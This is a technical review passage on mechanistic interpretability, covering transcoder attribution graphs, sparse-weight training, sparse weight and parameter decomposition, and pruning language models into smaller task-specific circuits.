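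The better way to test a graph is to change features in the original model and see whether the effects match it. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

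Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. This correlation somewhat overstates the support for the graph, because holding attention fixed almost guarantees that a feature's direct effects match it. Only the indirect effects are a real test. When the researchers made the same change in the original and local replacement models, the results were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but became less similar over further layers.

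*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, penalising the transcoder during training when its derivatives differ from the MLP's. Without this penalty, the derivatives can match poorly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features have read and write vectors close to those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for about half of all feature activations. They also matched the MLP's derivatives much better than the other features did.

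Many of the other features may be products of the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Neuron features made up a smaller share of the matches in wider transcoders. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, and fewer than half of those were neuron features.

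They also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and corrected the output with a trained linear map. The resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original than models with transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The comparison is biased towards the neurons, because the map was trained directly to reduce KL divergence and standard transcoders are not. But together with the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found with RelP, the result weakens the case that neurons are the wrong units, at least in later layers.

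Transcoder features still capture some things that neurons do not. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76 percent of the time, and the neuron almost never did. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders and SAEs on a model whose true features are known. Transcoder features matched the true ones better than SAE features did, but still only approximately. Their write vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for SAEs.

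### The missing explanation of attention

Transcoder graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token.

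Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. A head's score for two tokens is a product of their residual streams. If an SAE writes each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with the term

a_i a_j × (v_i^T W_Q^T W_K v_j)

for feature i at the token that attends and feature j at the token it attends to, plus terms for constants and errors. In the example, the relevant heads responded to a feature for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally". When the researchers removed that feature from what these heads could match, the model suggested generic aunt names instead.

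This explains the score for one token, but the softmax weighs each token's score against the others, so a full explanation must also cover why the other tokens scored lower. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Another drawback is that the method uses SAEs on the residual stream, so the links through MLPs again depend on the input text.

Researchers can also replace attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Lorsa, a trained substitute for an attention layer. Lorsa has thousands of heads, few of them active at once, and each writes along a single direction. The same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what they call complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers circuit graphs from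 such a model for Qwen3-1.7B, with attention units as nodes beside the transcoder features. Replacing attention makes more of the computation visible, but it adds a second approximation that researchers have to check against the original model.

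## Can training or rewriting a model with sparse weights give smaller circuits?

Transcoders make circuits easier to trace by adding a second network that imitates the model. One can instead train a new model in which almost every weight is zero, or rewrite an existing model's weights as a sum of simpler parts. Both approaches have given much smaller circuits on simple tasks. But sparse training takes a lot of compute, and rewriting usually only approximates the original model. A circuit that looks small under one test can also look much larger under a stricter one.

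### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They calculated gradients for all the weights, so a zeroed weight could return if its next update was large enough. Training began with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of the run. The limit on nonzero weights also covered biases and token embeddings. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the model.

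A neuron with only a few connections can't spread one concept over hundreds of coordinates of the residual stream. The coordinates of a sparse model also aren't interchangeable with other axes, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

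### Pruning to a fixed loss

To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, the choice is between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it is between `.add` and `+=` after a variable, and the right answer depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

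Their nodes are very small: a single neuron, a single query, key or value channel of a head, or a single coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has an on/off mask, and a removed node outputs its average activation over the training text. The search minimises

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

with a version of the straight-through estimator. Afterwards, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits, and they are unsure whether this is justified in general. The search is sensitive to its settings, so they ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

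Learning masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient scores. Hard-concrete gates did no better than the paper's own method.

The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with equal pretraining loss. Part of this difference arises because weights set to zero don't count as edges. If a circuit keeps 10 neurons and the 20 coordinates they read, a dense model has 200 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a handful. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but the circuit doesn't necessarily have 16 times fewer neurons.

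Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model. This severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. It works in two steps.

1. The first MLP layer computes two values at the opening quotation mark. A "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. A "quote type" value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
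2. At the end of the string, a head in a later layer attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is constant, so it always looks for a quotation mark.

If the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0, the softmax gives the mark 94 percent of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

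The query–key channel, the value channel and the two neurons in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think that with so few connections, a person might be able to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A harder task requires the model to remember whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copies the type. The channels involved have 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about finding such a circuit without task examples.

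### A prediction from the bracket circuit

The circuit for closing lists led to predictions about the full model. One head estimates nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal from three coordinates of the embedding. A later head compares this estimate with an attention sink, a fixed score that draws attention away from the tokens. Normally, only a nested list gives an estimate high enough to exceed the sink, and the head then makes the model predict two closing brackets.

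The model estimates nesting depth by averaging over the whole text, so brackets outside the list affect the estimate. As Gao and colleagues predicted, the model wrongly closed a flat list with two brackets when they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. It also made the mistakes they predicted on long nested lists, and these followed the value of the single coordinate that stores the depth estimate. Dense models made these mistakes too.

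These predictions are stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the search for the circuit did not use such inputs. But the description is less complete than the one for strings. It has 7 nodes and 4 edges only because the researchers removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description add another 1,217.

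### Can one interpret a single weight?

A weight may be easy to interpret on one task but do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights on text like each model's training data. They removed one weight at a time, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters.

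To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.001, a recovery of 90 percent, while restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise only to 0.008, a recovery of 20 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

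The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column includes only rules that passed reliably across ten more text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
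| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. By the strictest measure, the sparse one had about six times as many interpretable weights. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed in the sparse models. Still, 85 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had no reliable short rule. A passing rule also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

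Sparse activations can give small circuits without sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their values. A language model given a written description of a neuron correctly predicted 87 percent of the time whether the neuron would be active on new text, compared with 61 percent for a dense model of equal loss. For 14 of 15 predictions, a circuit of at most 50 neurons recovered 95 percent of the full model's probability for the next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit explains one prediction on one prompt and leaves the attention heads intact, so these sizes are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues' task circuits.

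### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of equal ability. One reason is that GPUs can't skip scattered zeros efficiently. The largest models that stayed interpretable had tens of millions of nonzero weights. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe scaling beyond that size as difficult. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the leading dense ones.

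They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are pairs of small maps, one pair before every attention and MLP layer. One map in each pair translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other translates in the opposite direction. The sparse model was trained to predict text, and the bridges were trained so that translated activations match the other model's real ones. The training also used hybrids, which run one model up to some layer, translate its activations and finish with the other model. A hybrid should give the same predictions as the dense model.

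For the test, they used a sparse model and a dense model, each with four layers, and a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the coordinate for the type of quotation mark and calculated how it would change if the mark were single. They then translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a coordinate that signals whether a line should end in a colon, as after `while True`. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

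These two results suggest that the models represent some of the same information in ways the bridge can translate. They don't show that the dense model computes this information with the same circuit, because the test changes an activation without tracing how the dense model produced it.

### Replacing one matrix with two sparse ones

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) starts from a dense model that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

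W ≈ AB

The inner dimension of this product provides new units. Unit i reads from the input h through column i of A and writes to the output through row i of B:

z_i = h · (column i of A)

output = z_1 × (row 1 of B) + … + z_m × (row m of B)

Suppose a unit computes 0.5 × input 3 − 1 × input 7 and adds 2 × its value to output 2. If input 3 is 4 and input 7 is 1, the unit's value is 1, so it adds 2 to output 2. A researcher can mean-ablate this path while the other units in the matrix keep their values.

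To find A and B, Yan and colleagues collect activations on sample text and minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Like SparseGPT, this preserves the layer's outputs on typical inputs rather than every weight equally. No practical method finds the exact optimum, so they improve A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeat. The method comes from work on compression by Vladimir Boza and Vladimir Macko.

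They first replaced one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. SWD needed 16,384 tokens of text to produce a replacement that raised the model's loss by less than 0.001. The transcoders used for comparison needed about 2 million. On the IOI, greater-than, docstring and gendered-pronoun tasks, circuits of SWD units needed far fewer edges to preserve performance.

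With zero ablation, a sparser version of SWD preserved full performance on the greater-than task with 12,303 edges, while a transcoder needed 184,320. The transcoder circuit had only 48 features, but each one connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs. Counting edges therefore favours SWD, though its circuits generally had fewer units as well.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from the zeros or just from splitting W into units. They wrote W as a product of two dense matrices, once using singular value decomposition and once using random axes. Both products equal W, so approximation errors can't explain any difference. The dense versions' circuits needed more edges than SWD's on all four tasks. When the researchers counted units instead of edges, the dense versions were competitive on IOI and in parts of the docstring test. Most of SWD's saving therefore comes from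 each unit having few connections.

The small circuits in this experiment cover only one matrix, and the rest of GPT-2 still runs normally. They may need few units because that matrix contributes little to the task. SWD's lead was less clear when the researchers replaced a whole MLP layer, which is what transcoders are designed to do. When they extended the one-matrix test to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, SWD again needed fewer edges.

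### Rewriting all of GPT-2 small

In the most ambitious test, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors built up from layer to layer, so they fine-tuned only the nonzero entries of A and B. For comparison, they trained a sparse model of the same dimensions from scratch, with nearly the same number of nonzero weights.

| Model | Text used (million tokens) | Nonzero weights (millions) | Loss |
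|---|---|---|---|
| SWD before fine-tuning | 4.2 | 26.8 | 3.90 |
| SWD after fine-tuning | 20.6 | 26.8 | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 | 26.8 | 3.45 |

SWD matched the loss of sparse training with 20.6 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the text. That count excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so the saving applies to someone who already has a dense model. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so SWD violates the ban on retraining that keeps a circuit tied to the original model.

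The two models' circuits were about the same size on greater-than and gendered pronouns. On docstring and IOI, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely lowered its score and sometimes raised it. Removing SWD's circuits reduced performance on all four tasks.

The choice of units may explain the weak results. In the model trained from scratch, circuits could include only MLP neurons, whereas SWD also had units in the attention matrices. The circuits found by hand for IOI and docstring consist of attention heads. If the sparse model also solves those tasks with attention, removing MLP neurons would leave the main mechanism in place.

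This comparison provides little evidence about Gao and colleagues' own models, because the model that Yan and colleagues trained kept about 32 percent of its weights rather than 0.1 percent, had no limit on its activations, and had completed only 58 percent of its planned training.

SWD's units are also not unique, since they can change with the sample text, the starting values and the number of nonzero entries allowed. Circuits in models trained to be sparse have a similar problem. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with Gao and colleagues' rule, using three random starts at each level of sparsity. According to Yan and colleagues' summary of the results, the exact circuit can change with the pruning threshold and the representation of queries and keys, even when broader descriptions of it stay the same.

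### Splitting weights into subcomponents

Parameter decomposition also writes weights as a sum of parts, but it looks for parts that the model needs on only a few inputs. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), learns a set of vectors, each as large as the whole network, that add up to the network's weights. Storing many such vectors takes too much memory for a large model. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, uses smaller parts and tests them by ablating random combinations. Researchers mainly used both versions to study toy networks.

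Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend the method to a small language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as

W = U_1 V_1^T + U_2 V_2^T + … + Δ

Each term U_c V_c^T is a subcomponent that reads one direction, V_c, and writes another, U_c. Training keeps the remainder Δ small.

Removing a subcomponent is different from pruning a weight. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two subcomponents, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

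| Input | Output of W | First subcomponent | Second subcomponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

For each of the two inputs, one subcomponent produces the whole output, and removing the other has no effect. Pruning any of the four weights, however, would change the output for both inputs. A subcomponent can spread over every entry of a matrix, and one weight can belong partly to many subcomponents. Subcomponents also don't depend on the axes of the residual stream, because their read and write directions would rotate with the stream.

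A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance g at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). VPD trains the subcomponents and this network together, with penalties that favour low importance and infrequent use. Multiplying each subcomponent by any number between its g and 1 must also leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Training tests this with random numbers and with adversarial ones, which another optimiser finds by trying to change the output as much as possible.

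VPD is stricter than ordinary mask learning. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so ordinary mask learning would drop them to make the circuit smaller. VPD has to mark both as necessary, because removing only one would shift the logit by 5.

The requirement also prevents a trivial solution in which the decomposition stores a separate part for every training text and switches on only the matching one. This decomposition would reproduce the outputs without showing how the model computes them.

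### What VPD found

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, with an average of 205 per token. Keeping only those with an importance above 0.1 raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.95, which the original model had reached after 11 percent of its training.

The decomposition was robust to weak adversaries but not to strong ones. When the adversary took 20 optimisation steps to find a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25.3, so some of these combinations still have a large effect on the model's output.

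When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the MLPs, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while standard transcoders are trained to imitate each layer separately. Under matched training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. VPD did avoid a problem common in larger transcoders, which tend to split a broad feature into many narrow ones. The number of subcomponents VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times that of the main experiment.

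VPD also decomposes attention, which standard transcoders leave out. Most of its attention subcomponents spread over several heads. In the second layer, for example, one query and one key subcomponent together direct several heads to recent tokens. When the researchers removed this pair's contribution to the attention scores, those heads stopped attending to recent tokens. A circuit diagram with whole heads as nodes would split this mechanism across several nodes.

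### Six parts or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used an ordinary mask search to find the subcomponents behind this prediction, and it returned a circuit of six. When they also required the circuit to withstand random and adversarial ablations, the search returned 150. The table shows the probability of "her" when each circuit runs with everything outside it ablated in different ways.

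| Ablation of the rest | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit has a simple explanation. One path carries the princess's gender to the word "lost", and the other detects the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. The circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", so it has not just memorised one prompt. But it leaves out parts that suppress other predictions, so an adversary can easily make it fail.

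Bushnaq and colleagues argue that most circuits from ordinary mask searches probably have this weakness. Their example is good evidence that a small sufficient circuit can leave out much of the computation, but it doesn't show that all 150 parts belong in a useful explanation. They point out that a strong enough adversary can combine tiny effects from practically inactive parts, and they don't know how much robustness to require. Even the larger circuit performs worse than the full model under adversarial ablation, and with the learned mask its predictions are far more confident than the model's.

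Bushnaq and colleagues also used a subcomponent to edit the model. They chose one that is active at the start of text emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", which turned the emoticon into a surprised face. Fine-tuning a small add-on to the same matrix with 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the edit did, but unrelated text more. With 947 examples, fine-tuning disturbed both less. They say they picked an unusually favourable case.

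Yan and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to VPD. They applied it to one matrix of GPT-2 small, and after 1.6 billion tokens its loss was still too far from the original model's to compare circuits fairly. They therefore changed its objective to reproducing the matrix's outputs instead of the model's final predictions. This version reached the required loss after 4.2 million tokens, but its circuits needed many more edges than SWD's.

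The original version did not match the loss, which is a drawback for anyone who needs a close replacement. The edge counts are less informative because VPD does not try to make its read and write directions sparse. The altered version also trained only with its learned masks, without the adversarial ablations that distinguish VPD from earlier methods, so its circuits are a poor guide to those VPD would find in its intended form.

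## Can an extracted circuit run as a smaller model?

An extracted circuit can run as a smaller model on narrow tasks with a one-token answer. Researchers have deleted more than four-fifths of GPT-2 small's non-embedding weights with almost no loss of accuracy on one such task. They have also made 8-billion-parameter models several times faster at answering multiple-choice questions about images. There is much less evidence about longer answers, or about inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

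### Ablating a part does not delete it

Most circuit experiments run the full model. Researchers attach hooks, pieces of code that overwrite a component's output while the model runs. The component stays in memory, and the model normally computes its output before the hook replaces it. The hooks take time to run, so the ablated model is usually slower than the original. Interchange ablation takes even more compute, because the full model must also process the altered prompt that supplies the replacement values.

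Circuits defined by edges are especially hard to turn into small models, because a head still has to run if even one later component uses its output.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) therefore deletes whole heads and MLPs. A zero-ablated component adds nothing to the residual stream, so deleting its matrices gives exactly the same result. A mean-ablated component always adds the same average output, so a constant bias vector can replace it. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers and replaces a head with 196,608 weights. If a layer loses several heads, their average outputs add up to a single bias.

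Replacing parts with constants is an older idea. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked in the language model RoBERTa for "skill neurons", MLP neurons whose activation predicts the right label in a classification task, such as whether a film review is positive. In nine of the model's 12 layers, they kept the top 2 percent of neurons, fixed the others at their average activations and merged these constants into biases. They left the attention layers and embeddings in place, so 66.6 percent of the parameters remained, and the model ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on a CPU. Accuracy fell from 91.8 to 89.3 percent on film reviews, and from 76.8 to 70.0 percent on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) used attribution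 scores to cut a separate model for each task without retraining.

### Deleting most of GPT-2 small

García-Carrasco and colleagues use much the same search as ACDC, but test whole heads, and optionally MLPs, instead of edges. If ablating a component raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold, they permanently delete it.

They ran the search on IOI, greater-than and predicting the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". The table gives percentages averaged over five runs with mean ablation. The last column is the share of the hand-found circuit's heads that survived.

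| Task | Parts tested | Accuracy | Parameters removed | Time saved | Hand-found heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | Heads | 99.92 | 32.88 | 83.56 | 20.00 |
| Acronyms | Heads and MLPs | 78.64 | 63.70 | 86.20 | 40.00 |
| IOI | Heads | 100.00 | 28.66 | 57.58 | 57.40 |
| IOI | Heads and MLPs | 96.53 | 72.31 | 82.78 | 35.65 |
| Greater-than | Heads | 100.00 | 32.65 | 77.78 | 37.50 |
| Greater-than | Heads and MLPs | 99.84 | 82.77 | 88.33 | 25.00 |

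The smallest greater-than model has 14.7 million parameters, about as many as three MLPs and two or three heads. This count excludes the embeddings, which the pruned model still needs. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 numbers for each, which adds roughly 39 million parameters. Including them makes the reduction about 57 percent instead of 83.

The time savings may also overstate the reduction in arithmetic. The first acronym model kept only two heads but all 12 MLPs, which hold two-thirds of the weights in the layers. Its arithmetic can't have fallen by 84 percent, so part of the time saving probably comes from overhead in the software that ran the full model.

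These results depended on mean ablation. With zero ablation on the acronym task, accuracy collapsed once the search had removed more than about 20 percent of the parameters. On the greater-than task, zero ablation instead raised accuracy to 100 percent for some very small models. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that these models always answered 99, which counts as correct for every start year. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a greater-than model still compares years.

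For comparison, they trained small models from scratch to reproduce GPT-2 small's logits, a form of distillation. At the same sizes as the pruned models, these models reached about 2 percent on IOI, 11 to 13 percent on acronyms and 78 to 93 percent on greater-than. But each was trained on only the 150 to 250 prompts used for pruning. The comparison shows that extraction needs little data when a trained model is available, though distillation might still work with more data.

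### Why so many known heads are missing

Few of the pruned models keep even half of the heads that researchers had found by hand. García-Carrasco and colleagues say this is because some of those heads contribute very little and a constant can replace others. Most of the remaining heads belong to the known circuits.

On IOI, the second reason may matter a great deal. Every prompt used the same template, in which two people go to a place and the first one named gives something to the second, so the right answer is always the second name. Each head's output was also averaged over prompts from the same task. A head that signals that the first name occurs twice sends nearly the same signal on every prompt, so a bias can replace it. The pruned model could then score 100 percent by always copying the second name. On prompts where the second person named is the giver, that bias would point to the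 wrong person.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues avoided this in their IOI study by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. The constants left in the model after deletion are legitimate if every future prompt follows the template, but then the model no longer has to solve the whole task.

The small acronym model, which has two heads, is not a faithful copy either. It gets 99.9 percent of the prompts right, while the full model gets about 91 percent.

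### Circuits in larger models

Haider and colleagues pruned two Llama models and found that they could remove at least as large a share of the larger one as of the smaller one. They suggest that a larger model has more redundancy rather than denser circuits. But their circuits can't run alone, because the removed nodes take their values from an altered prompt.

*Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed averages instead. It studies five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Each prompt contains image tokens, a question, fixed instructions and a last position where the model gives its answer. The search learns a separate gate for each head and MLP layer at each kind of token. A head can therefore run on the question while its average for image tokens replaces it on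 the image. Other tokens can still attend to a token that the circuit has stopped updating.

The search minimizes the circuit's size while keeping the KL divergence between its answers and the full model's on validation questions below a limit. A circuit might meet this limit by answering from the question alone, without using the image, so training also swaps or blanks image tokens and requires the circuit's answers to change as the full model's do.

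With a limit of 0.25, the circuits needed 4.1 to 42.2 percent of the language model's arithmetic. Circuits for questions about whether an object is present needed the least, at most 13.6 percent, and those for questions about diagrams needed the most, at least 32.8 percent. With a stricter limit of 0.15, the range was 6.4 to 71.2 percent, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the full model in 16 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

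Shijo and colleagues also adapted the method of Haider and colleagues to use fixed averages. On one benchmark with Qwen3-VL-8B, their own circuit needed 16.9 percent of the arithmetic at a divergence of 0.212. The adapted circuits needed 43.5 percent at a divergence of 0.184 and 35.0 percent at 0.290. Choosing parts separately for each kind of token evidently reduces the arithmetic a lot.

With 16 questions about each image, the language-model part of Qwen3-VL-8B ran up to 10.9 times as fast, but the whole system ran only up to 2.7 times as fast, because a separate network must first encode the image and the circuit does not change that network. If encoding takes 40 milliseconds and the language model takes 60, making the language model ten times as fast reduces the total from 100 to 46. With one question per image, there is less language-model work to save, and the speed-up was 1.35 to 1.78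 times.

### Can pruning create a narrow model?

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ask whether a specialised model, such as a coding assistant that doesn't need to know Roman history, can be built directly or has to come from a general one. They first trained small networks on a hierarchical task. In each of four simple problems, the networks had to determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits was odd. In a compound problem, they had to do the same for all 16 bits together.

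Of 40 two-layer networks trained on the simple and compound problems together, 27 learned the compound one within 2 billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on compound examples alone learned it. In this task, a network needs broad training to acquire a narrow skill. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and note that people train some specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, without broad data.

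They then trained networks on two unrelated compound problems and tried to keep only one skill by deleting the neurons that mattered least to it. The skills were often entangled. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining could bring back part of the second. The skills were much more entangled in some training runs than in others.

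A penalty called the group lasso can separate them. It treats all the weights into and out of a neuron as a group g and adds to the loss

λ × Σ_g √(Σ_{i ∈ g} θ_i²)

A neuron with weights 3 and 4 contributes 5 to the sum, and halving both weights halves its contribution. Unlike a penalty on squared weights, this penalty pulls towards zero just as strongly as the weights shrink, so neurons the task doesn't need can disappear completely. Michaud and colleagues trained the network with this penalty for 10,000 more steps on one compound problem. They could then delete more neurons without losing that skill, and they could no longer recover the other skill at any level of pruning. The penalty changes the weights, so the result is a new model rather than a circuit of the old one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) similarly uses further training to concentrate a language model's behaviour into a circuit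 small enough to test thoroughly.

In a test on handwritten digits, the narrow task was to recognise even digits, with a target of 97 percent accuracy. Pruning a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons reached the target with fewer neurons and less data than distillation or training from scratch. The other two methods could not reach it consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

For language models, Michaud and colleagues pruned MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates from Llama-3.2-1B, then retrained the remaining network on the narrow task of predicting Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this gave a much lower loss than training a new model, with or without an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The group lasso again made neurons easier to remove, but pruning and retraining without it was more efficient.

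The pruned models probably do better than the distilled ones because they start with trained weights rather than random ones. The advantage does not seem to come from finding a Python circuit, since after enough retraining, models with randomly chosen parts removed did as well as models pruned by gradient scores. In one comparison, where both had lost half of their neurons and a fifth of their stream coordinates, they returned to the original loss of about 1.3 after the same number of steps.

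Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama has no separate set of Python neurons, at least none that they can find with their scores. The scores themselves may partly explain the result. On a logarithmic scale, they had a correlation of 0.80 with the true effects of removing neurons, but only 0.05 with the effects of removing stream coordinates, so the choice of coordinates was close to random in both cases.

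### One score for compression, circuits and unwanted behaviour

Gradient scores can also show what to remove. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use a single score for three purposes and change only the example texts. They compute it by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind RelP. If input a_i reaches output z_j through weight w_ij, the weight receives the share

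R_ij = (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × R_j

where R_j is the output's own relevance to the prediction. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4 whose relevance is 2. Their weights receive 3 and −1.

Hatefi and colleagues used LRP and Wanda to compress three Llama-type models by removing half their weights, with ordinary web text as the examples. LRP did slightly worse than Wanda in most comparisons. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy fell from 59.7 percent to 54.7 percent with LRP and 55.9 percent with Wanda. LRP improved with more examples, but it took about five times as long as Wanda per example and, on the smallest model, needed about 60 gigabytes of memory compared with Wanda's 5.

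With IOI sentences as the examples, LRP found smaller circuits of weights in the language model OPT-125M than Wanda or plain gradients did. This fits the purpose of each score, since LRP traces the model's answer, whereas Wanda uses only weights and activations.

No method worked well when it removed whole attention heads, and Hatefi and colleagues conclude that the task needs all the heads to work together. But they replaced the removed heads with zeros. In GPT-2 small, García-Carrasco and colleagues found zero ablation far more damaging than mean ablation. Many of OPT's heads may therefore supply only a constant.

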